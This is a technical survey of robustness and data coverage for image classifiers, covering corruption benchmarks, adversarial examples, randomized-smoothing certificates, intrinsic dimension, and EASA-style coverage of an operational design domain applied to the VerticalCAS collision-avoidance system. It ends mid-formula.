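In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of common corruptions. It applies 15 of them to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects and four digital changes. For each corruption c, a network's score is

CE(c) = (sum of its error rates over the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

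Each error is measured relative to that of AlexNet, an early image network, so that hard corruptions such as fog don't dominate the result. The average of these relative errors over all 15 corruptions, in percent, is the *mean corruption error* (mCE).

ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, meaning it made about 23 percent fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs. On unmodified photographs it made 45 percent fewer, with an error rate of 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5 percent, so about half of its relative advantage disappeared under corruption. Its score ranged from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur.

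Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, because the test was meant to show how a network handles unfamiliar damage. Training on web images has since undermined that purpose. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar blurred, noisy and compressed pictures in LAION, a huge web collection used for training, so a good score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with the damage. They built six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas people had been ahead in earlier tests of this kind. These distortions test the handling of unfamiliar damage better than ImageNet-C does, but scores on them are a poor guide to performance in ordinary fog.

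Recent models still differ on the older test, ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports scores of 19.6 for DINOv3, 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2, and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, a model trained on images with captions. SigLIP 2 was nevertheless slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on unmodified photographs.

Everyday image edits also disturb the representations that other software relies on. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and changes in contrast. The representations were generally not robust, and classifiers built on them lost accuracy. In the paper's tests, further training made the models more robust without making their representations less useful.

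*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses the mCE to compare vision-language models under 49 types of corruption. Qwen3-VL-30B did best on one set of questions, with 62.9 percent of the reference model's errors. On a harder set, InternVL3.5-14B did best, with 85.0 percent of the errors of a different reference model. Because the mCE compares total errors, a model that is more accurate without corruption can score better even if corruption adds just as many errors. Ranking the models by how much accuracy each one lost to corruption gave a different order.

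### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Adversarial examples surprised many researchers, since the same networks could withstand far larger random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that they should have expected them. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two labels is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels the image has. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. If a share μ of the noisy copies land on the wrong side, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

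d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If a model misclassifies 1 percent of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. A typical noisy copy is therefore more than 20 times as far from the original as the nearest error is.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies, then searched for the closest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. But when the prediction is based on one wrong label, an error with another label can be closer. In one case, a network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle, and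 the formula put the nearest "poodle" at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, while an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

They also apply a theorem that assumes nothing about the network. If the network misclassifies a fraction μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, and the evidence that the clean image is also close to an error is only experimental.

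If the two kinds of error are linked, noise training should help against both. In Ford and colleagues' experiments it did, but it mainly raised the tolerance for noise, and training on adversarial perturbations did more to increase the distance to the nearest error. By contrast, in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found that even large noise in training did not make them significantly less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, though it greatly reduced their accuracy.

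### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input when the classifier runs. It turns any classifier f, the *base classifier*, into a *smoothed classifier* g, which gives x the label that f gives most often to noisy copies x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The label that g gives x provably stays the same for all inputs within some radius of x. Others had proposed the method with weaker guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be proved solely from how often f gives each label to the noisy copies.

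Suppose f gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p, and p is above one half. Then g gives the same label to every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. This is the *certified radius*. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, the certificate needs only the probability p, so the method works with any classifier as it stands.

The proof asks how far the vote could fall if an attacker moves the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the winning share can't collapse at once. Among all base classifiers with the same p, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and puts all its wrong answers on the side towards which the image moves. For that classifier, the probability of the winning label falls to

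Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Any other f does at least as well. The radius is the distance formula from Ford and colleagues with p = 1 − μ. For an ordinary network that formula only estimates where the nearest error lies, but for g it gives a guaranteed minimum distance to any change of label.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. If an attacker moves the image by a distance of 1, the winning share could fall from 99 to 63 percent at worst, which is still a majority.

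Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

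About 99,100 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of 0.99 on p. A unanimous vote raises the bound only to 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, because if p were any lower, the chance of a unanimous vote would be under 0.1 percent. The inverse normal of 0.99993 is about 3.8, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius can't exceed about 1.9. Ten times as many votes would raise this limit only to about 2.2.

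### The price in accuracy and time

The base classifier has to recognize very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it with noise of the same σ. More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the picture. They certified 500 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 as the base classifier. In the table, certified accuracy is the percentage of images classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

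| Radius | Accuracy on unmodified images | Certified accuracy | Best σ for this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57 | 37 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44 | 12 | 1 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76 percent of unmodified images right, so even the mildest setting lowers accuracy by 9 points. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, but the vote was too close to call for 12 percent of the images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1 percent.

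### What the certificate does not cover

The guarantee applies only to the vote g, so the base classifier f may still fail under a tiny perturbation. Sutton and colleagues object that random samples are a very inefficient way to detect adversarial weakness in high dimensions. This is a good reason not to test f with noise, but it does not invalidate the certificate, which holds even if f makes errors near the input.

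A certificate does not show that the label is right, or that a person would still give the same label everywhere within the radius. Each certificate applies to only one image and has up to a 0.1 percent chance of having a radius that is too large. An attacker can also make the system abstain by changing the image within the radius until the vote is nearly even.

The certified region is small in most ways that matter to a user. A change of length 1 can alter 1,000 pixel values by only 8 steps each out of 255. If it is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph 224 pixels square, each value changes by less than one step. The one-pixel shift of a pen stroke has length 6.3, which is far larger than any radius in the table. Blur and fog usually exceed these radii too.

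Other forms of noise can certify regions of other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes uneven noise that certifies a region that extends further in some directions than others. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for rotations and shifts. Each form of noise has its own certificate, and the Gaussian certificate does not apply to the others.

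### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

A diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, can clean each noisy copy in one step before an ordinary classifier labels it, so the base classifier no longer has to be trained on noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) builds on this method and lets the noise level σ vary between images, because the best level differs from image to image. With 100,000 votes, σ = 0.25 can't certify any radius above about 0.95, while σ = 1 allows radii up to 3.8 but makes many images unreadable.

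Simply picking σ for each image would break the proof, which compares the votes for two nearby images under the same noise. An attacker could move the image to a point where the system picks another σ. Sun and colleagues therefore use two votes. The first picks σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The second classifies the image with that σ and certifies a radius within which the label stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and each vote gets half of the allowed chance of error.

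On CIFAR-10, this improved on earlier methods with adjustable noise by a relative 15.6 percent at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0 percent at 0.75. The gains on ImageNet ranged from 8.6 to 17.1 percent at radii between 0.5 and 1.5. The second vote adds about 60 percent to the computation.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling over noisy images with a calculation on the network's class probabilities, which involve far fewer numbers than the pixels. They report that this cuts the computation per image nearly tenfold, doesn't require training the network on noisy images, and certifies more than standard smoothing on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On two small devices, a Raspberry Pi 4 and an Nvidia Jetson board, the method ran up to 494 times faster.

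## How many examples it would take to cover an input space

Augmentation, background swapping and smoothing all start from a finite set of examples and extend each example's label to nearby or related inputs. Whether these methods cover every input depends on how many examples there are and how far apart the examples are.

A set of examples *covers* an input space at distance ε if every input lies within ε of at least one example. Coverage is useful only if the correct output changes slowly as the input changes. Suppose it changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. If an example lies within 0.1 of a new input, copying that example's output gives an error of at most 0.5. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) use this argument in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* to show that an algorithm can learn what a ReLU network of limited size computes if a manageable number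 of samples covers the data manifold. Their definition of coverage is slightly weaker, since it lets a small fraction of inputs lie farther than ε from every example.

### Counting cells

If an input consists of d values between 0 and 1, dividing the range of each value into ten intervals of length 0.1 splits the input space into 10^d cells. One value gives 10 cells, two give 100, and three give 1,000. Putting an example in every cell therefore takes at least 10^d examples. This is feasible with three or four values, so engineers can cover an operating domain that they describe by a few parameters. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so covering its input space this way would take at least 10^784 examples.

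Even this count understates how many examples are needed. Two points in the same cell can be as much as 0.1√d apart, which is 0.37 in 14 dimensions. Guaranteeing an example within 0.1 of every input would require cells with sides of 0.027, which would raise the number of cells from 10^14 to about 10^22. Randomly collected examples also land in some cells many times before they reach others. Filling 100 equally likely cells takes about 519 random examples on average, 100 of them to fill the last cell. Filling 10^14 such cells takes an average of about 33 examples per cell.

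### How many dimensions the images have

Since real images occupy only a small part of the input space, the number of examples needed should be calculated from the images' intrinsic dimension, d, which researchers have to estimate from the images themselves. If points are evenly scattered on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In d dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by 2^d. Nearest-neighbour methods use this rule to infer d from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image. Local principal component analysis (local PCA) estimates d by counting the directions in which a small group of neighbouring images varies appreciably.

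Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, whose theory links adversarial weakness to the gap between the two dimensions, give these estimates:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | 38 | 9 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 13.4 | 27.7 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 14.9 | 31.7 |
| Ambient dimension, for comparison | 784 | 3,072 |

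The methods differ even on which dataset varies more. If each dimension is divided into ten intervals, their estimates give 10^13 to 10^38 cells for MNIST and 10^9 to 10^32 for CIFAR-10. At the lowest estimates, MNIST's 60,000 training images reach at most one cell in 170 million, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 reach at most one in 20,000. Spread evenly over 13 dimensions, one per cell, 60,000 examples would allow only about 2.3 intervals per dimension.

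Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, also used nearest neighbours. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on the number of neighbours. To check the method, they applied it to artificial images from a generator with only ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates settled around 10.

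A newer method gives much higher figures. A diffusion model learns which way to move a slightly noisy image to bring it back to the data manifold. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, add many small random perturbations to one image and record which way the model would move each result. These directions are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, so subtracting the number of independent directions from the ambient dimension gives the intrinsic dimension. On spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions, the method gave 11 and 51. For MNIST, *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) quotes 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and reports that nearest-neighbour estimates were severely too low.

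The nearest-neighbour estimates are probably low because even the closest images are far apart. The method assumes that images are evenly spread within a small neighbourhood, but *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) reports that even the two closest training images in CIFAR-10 are a seventh as far apart as an average pair. The diffusion estimate for the digit 9 is close to 153, the number of straight directions that account for 95 percent of MNIST's variance. The manifold may therefore have many more dimensions than the nearest-neighbour figures suggest, and the cell counts above may be far too small.

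### What symmetry removes from the count

If a network is invariant, one example represents its whole orbit, so the examples only have to cover the set of orbits. Horizontal shifts, vertical shifts, rotation and scale are four independent adjustments, so an orbit under all of them has at most four dimensions. If images vary in 14 dimensions and these adjustments account for four, the orbits differ from one another in the other ten. The number of cells to cover then falls from 10^14 to 10^10, which is still about 170,000 for every training image in MNIST.

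The saving is often smaller. Rotating a centred disc doesn't change it, so rotation adds no dimension to its orbit. Invariance also removes only variation that is in the data. LeCun and colleagues had already centred the MNIST digits and scaled them to a standard size, so position and size probably account for little of the estimated dimension.

A finite group divides the number of cells by at most the number of its transformations, and by less where images are symmetric, but it doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. The four quarter turns reduce 10^14 cells to no fewer than 2.5 × 10^13. The 3,136 combinations of a circular shift and a quarter turn reduce them to no fewer than about 3 × 10^10.

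A theorem about learning supports both rules. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, study a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, as some very wide neural networks effectively do. With n noisy examples, the error beyond the unavoidable minimum shrinks in proportion to

(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2))

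where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, V is the volume of the set of orbits, d is its dimension, and s measures how smooth the true function is. A finite group with |G| transformations divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by |G|. A continuous group lowers d by at most its own dimension. With s = 10, for example, ten times as many examples divide the error by 3.9 when d is 14 and by 4.6 when d is 10.

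Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no other method can improve on this rate in general. But the full gain may require a lot of data. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that, for finite groups, the gain approaches the size of the group only as the number of examples grows. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem applies only to compact groups, which include rotations and circular shifts but not unlimited changes of scale. For scale, the loss of a dimension therefore rests only on counting adjustments.

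### Why networks generalise without coverage

The cell count is a heuristic for the worst case, where the label in one cell gives no information about the label in the next. Real labels are much more regular. If a flat boundary separates two classes in 14 dimensions, 15 numbers determine it, and a few hundred examples can locate it fairly well while leaving almost all of the 10^14 cells empty. The kernel regression theorem also relies on regularity. The smoother the true function, the less the dimension matters, because s becomes larger relative to d/2 in the exponent.

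Pope and colleagues tested how much dimension matters for an actual network. They generated pictures of two dog breeds by varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 inputs to an image generator, then trained a ResNet-18 to tell the breeds apart. The network needed more training pictures to reach the same accuracy when more inputs varied. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels square, with the number of varied inputs fixed, made little difference to how many it needed. On real datasets the pattern was less regular, so other properties of the data must matter too.

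Data with a low intrinsic dimension can still be hard to learn from. A curve is one-dimensional, but a long enough curve can wind past exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. Kiani and colleagues prove that on such curves, even networks with one hidden layer are exponentially hard to learn for a broad class of algorithms that includes most training methods. The number of samples needed to cover a d-dimensional manifold at resolution ε grows roughly as its volume divided by ε^d. The simple count of 10^d assumes a volume of one. A curve of length one million, for example, needs ten million intervals of length 0.1.

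### Whether test images lie between training images

Another common idea of coverage is that a network is safe when it *interpolates*, meaning that a new input lies between the training examples. Formally, this usually means that the input lies in the *convex hull* of the training set, which contains every weighted average of the examples with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

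Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new images practically never fall inside the convex hull of the training images. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100, the threshold is about 10^13 points.

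Their experiments on real images show the same decline. They took the 512 numbers with which a pretrained network represents each CIFAR image and kept a random few of them. With 10 numbers, 92 percent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training data. With 20, 21 percent did, and with 30, none did. Using all the pixels, Yousefzadeh found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the hull of its dataset's training images.

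A circle shows why this is a poor test of whether the examples are adequate. If 100 training points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, their hull is a 100-sided polygon, and every other point on the circle lies outside it. By this criterion, a network has to extrapolate to every new point on the circle, even though none is more than 0.0005 from the hull. Balestriero and colleagues likewise found that a low intrinsic dimension doesn't make new points more likely to fall inside the hull. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, which is two for a circle.

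Real test images lie farther from the hull than points on this circle do. In Yousefzadeh's measurements, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about a quarter of the hull's diameter away, and moving a test image to the hull visibly changes the object in it. He calls the task moderate extrapolation.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull should be computed in a smaller space. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy, and in that compressed space the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull. However, compression can itself put points inside a hull. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies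 in the hull of the others. When standard methods reduced the corners to two dimensions, many appeared to lie between the others.

Both sides nevertheless reject the hull as a way to predict how well a network will do. Balestriero and colleagues point out that networks perform very well on images outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples predicted correct answers better than being inside the hull did. It is therefore better to judge a dataset by how close new inputs are to their nearest training examples. These distances are preferably measured in the network's representation, because harmless and important changes to an image can produce similar pixel distances.

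### What a million successful tests establish

If there are too many cells to fill, random testing might still show that the empty ones are harmless. If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of seeing no failure in N independently drawn inputs is (1 − p)^N. For N = 1,000,000, this probability is 5 percent when p is about 3 in a million, so a million tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below that value.

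The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a network fails on every image of a cow on a beach, and such images make up one in ten million of the test distribution. A test set of a million images has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. If the network is then used where 1 percent of the images show cows on beaches, it will fail on at least 1 percent of the images there.

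If an input space is divided into 10^10 cells, a million tests can reach at most one in 10,000 of them, so a low failure rate doesn't mean that the tests have covered most of the space. Inputs in the remaining cells may be very rare under the test distribution, but an attacker can choose one deliberately.

### Stable under noise but easily attacked

Testers can also sample around a single image by adding random noise. Sutton and colleagues prove how little this reveals when the boundary between two labels is flat. If the boundary lies at distance a from an image, and random perturbations come evenly from a ball of radius b around it, the probability that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

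½(1 − a²/b²)^(n/2)

where n is the ambient dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. Even when the ball's radius is five times the distance to the boundary, the probability is at most about 3 in 10^28. An attacker who knows the right direction needs only one step.

Sutton and colleagues compared this with trained networks. They looked for a small adversarial perturbation of each test image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to several times as large. The first column of figures gives the percentage of images for which the attack succeeded. The other columns give the percentage of those images that the network misclassified under at least one random perturbation. A dash means they did not run the test.

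| Test images | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2 times as large | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 90.0 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs of classes | 53.0 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 77.0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2 | – | – | 2.5 |

The CIFAR-10 networks labelled 95.8 percent of unmodified test images correctly, so neither ordinary testing nor moderate noise would have revealed the problem. Random noise causes far more errors than the formula allows, so the boundaries of real networks are not flat at these distances, and the formula overstates how well the weakness is hidden. Still, on ImageNet, the dataset with the most dimensions, 2,000 attempts with noise up to ten times as large as the attack failed to reveal the weakness in more than 97 percent of the vulnerable images.

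### Two concentric spheres

Nobody knows the exact data manifold for photographs, so a tester can't tell whether a network has learned all of it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, therefore built a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere the point is on. Measuring the point's distance from the origin solves the task perfectly.

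They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then started from random points on the inner sphere and searched for errors by repeatedly stepping in the direction that raised the loss and rescaling the point to length 1. This keeps the search on the data manifold, where every point is a legitimate input with a known label. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

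An error region can be both extremely rare and close to almost every point because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, a random point's coordinate along any given direction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. If the network fails on a cap around one pole that contains 1 percent of the sphere, the cap begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. A typical point has a height near zero, so it is roughly 0.1 away from the cap.

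A cap is the best case, because Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that no other region of the same size is farther away on average. Gilmer and colleagues use their theorem to derive a limit for any network. If μ is the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

whatever the network's design. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1 percent to about 2 in a million. In 60 training runs with three designs, the measured distances were close to this limit.

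One of the three designs could solve the task exactly. It squares its hidden values instead of using ReLU, and its decision depends on 500 coefficients, which must all lie between 0.59 and 1 for the network to make no errors. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million tests, yet at least 325 of the coefficients were outside this range. On a typical input, the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low, but an attacker can choose an input that gives the wrong ones more weight. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were within the range and no adversarial examples remained. Because its design suited the task, the network needed far fewer points than the more than 10^499 it would have taken to cover the inner sphere at a distance of 0.1.

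*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another solution that needs only a modest number of examples. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking every pair of points closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41 joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. A small perturbation barely changes these distances, so the classification stays correct. Like the squaring network, this method works because it suits the geometry of the spheres.

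The limit for spheres does not apply directly to images. MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can lie farther from them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1 percent of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows a network to be more robust without making fewer errors on ordinary test images.

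## Checking that data cover a declared operating domain

Engineers who build systems for aircraft, trains and cars describe the conditions in which a system has to work by a short list of parameters, such as altitude, time of day or rainfall, with a range for each. This declared set of conditions is the *operational design domain* (ODD). Covering a few parameters with examples is feasible, while covering the space of all photographs is not. The engineers then show that their data cover the ODD, and promise nothing about conditions outside it.

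### Completeness and representativeness

Data are *complete* if they include every combination of conditions in the ODD, and *representative* if the combinations occur in the same proportions as in use. Suppose a system will spend 70 percent of its time in dry daylight, 20 percent in dry nights, 9 percent in wet daylight and 1 percent in wet nights. A test set with 250 examples of each combination is complete but far from representative. A set with 705, 203, 92 and 0 examples, in that order, is close to representative but incomplete. A network that fails on every wet night and never otherwise would score 75 percent on the first set and 100 percent on the second, and would be right 99 percent of the time in use.

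The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both completeness and representativeness in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals, which splits the operational design domain (ODD) into boxes, and counting the examples in each box. To check representativeness, it suggests comparing the data with the expected distribution using standard statistical tests. In safety-related applications, the test set must also share no data points with the data used for training.

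EASA does not say how many boxes an applicant needs, and it expects assessing completeness to require extensive expert judgement in most cases. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), developers also lack guidance on how to define the ODD.

The concept paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Two newer texts may replace it. One is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA has put out for comment and which adds more AI techniques and more autonomous systems. The other is Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in which EASA responds to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply these specifications to each branch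 of aviation. In a paper for a conference on 7–11 September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 and the notice as proposals, so neither had replaced Issue 02 by then.

### From a list of conditions to a list of missing cases

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn EASA's request for completeness into a procedure with six steps:

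1. Group related parameters. For example, the type and the intensity of precipitation can become one parameter, provided that tests show no loss of distinctions that matter for safety.
2. Analyse how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow exactly from physics, and engineers have to estimate others from data.
3. Set constraints that remove impossible or harmless combinations.
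4. Divide each parameter into intervals, or *bins*, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one example. Coverage is this number divided by the number of combinations that remain after step 3, and it has to reach 100 percent.
6. Turn each empty combination into a new test scenario, run it, add the result to the data and count again.

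An estimated dependency between parameters helps less than an exact one. Data may show that heavy snow at 15 degrees is very rare, but the engineer still has to test that combination unless the authority agrees to leave out improbable ones. The procedure also needs parameters with a natural order. Engineers can order time of day by translating it into brightness, but a pure category such as aircraft type would need separate treatment.

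### The procedure applied to VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is an experimental collision-avoidance system in which neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. Its input has only five variables, which Stefani and colleagues divided as follows.

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
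| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to the closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine values | 9 | 1 |

The full product is 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. In the simulated encounters the intruder always flies level, so one bin is enough for its vertical speed. The researchers also merged the nine values of the previous advice into one, because the advice does not describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. These two changes leave 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

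Two constraints then shrink the list further. The first keeps only altitude differences that the own aircraft could close in time. Two aircraft are in conflict if they pass within 100 feet of each other vertically, and the own aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53 feet per second. With t seconds left, the largest difference that still matters is

100 + 53.3t feet, up to the limit of 1,500.

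At 10 seconds the altitude limit is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds onwards it includes the whole range. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart, for example because the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. The altitude limit removes about a fifth of the 192,000 combinations and the other constraint removes half of the rest, leaving 76,416, a reduction of 60.2 percent.

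Stefani and colleagues then counted how many combinations their earlier simulations had reached. The 1.97 million rows of data fell into just 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 percent. Of the 76,416 combinations that remained after the constraints, the simulations reached 2,001, or 2.62 percent. These low figures are unsurprising, since nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. A large dataset can cover few combinations because successive rows of one simulated flight are nearly alike. Each filled combination holds up to about 300 rows on average. Adding one well-chosen row for each of the 74,415 remaining empty combinations would fill them all and enlarge the dataset by less than 4 percent.

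Most of the reduction comes from the simplification, which cut the count by 99.7 percent before any constraint applied. But the simplification also means that a complete result would cover only encounters with an intruder in level flight. A combination tested after one previous advice would also count as tested after all nine. VerticalCAS has a separate neural network for each previous advice, so eight of the nine networks could go untested in that combination.

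The rule about aircraft moving apart is also questionable. Stefani and colleagues call these encounters non-critical, but that holds only if the network's advice is right. Suppose the own aircraft is 300 feet below the intruder and descending, with 30 seconds left. If the network wrongly advises a climb, the aircraft could meet. The constraints removed 4,454 of the 6,455 combinations the data had reached, and some of the removed combinations may belong in the test.

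### Whether the data follow the expected distribution

In August 2026 the same group addressed representativeness in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). They first set a target distribution for each parameter, preferably from real flights, or otherwise from reference simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order. The case study relies on expert judgement and engineering assumptions throughout.

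EASA names the chi-squared test as one way to compare data with a target. With n rows of data, a target share pᵢ for bin i and an observed count Qᵢ, the test computes

χ² = the sum of (Qᵢ − npᵢ)²/(npᵢ) over all bins

and rejects the data if χ² is above a limit that depends on the number of bins. The trouble is that χ² grows with n. Take 100 equal bins and suppose that half of them hold 1 percent too many rows and the other half 1 percent too few. With 197,000 rows, χ² is 19.7, well under the limit of 123. With 1.97 million rows and the same proportions, it is 197 and the data fail. The test did reject every parameter in the case study, including the time to closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform, as intended.

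A better question for large datasets is how far the data are from the target. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all bins,

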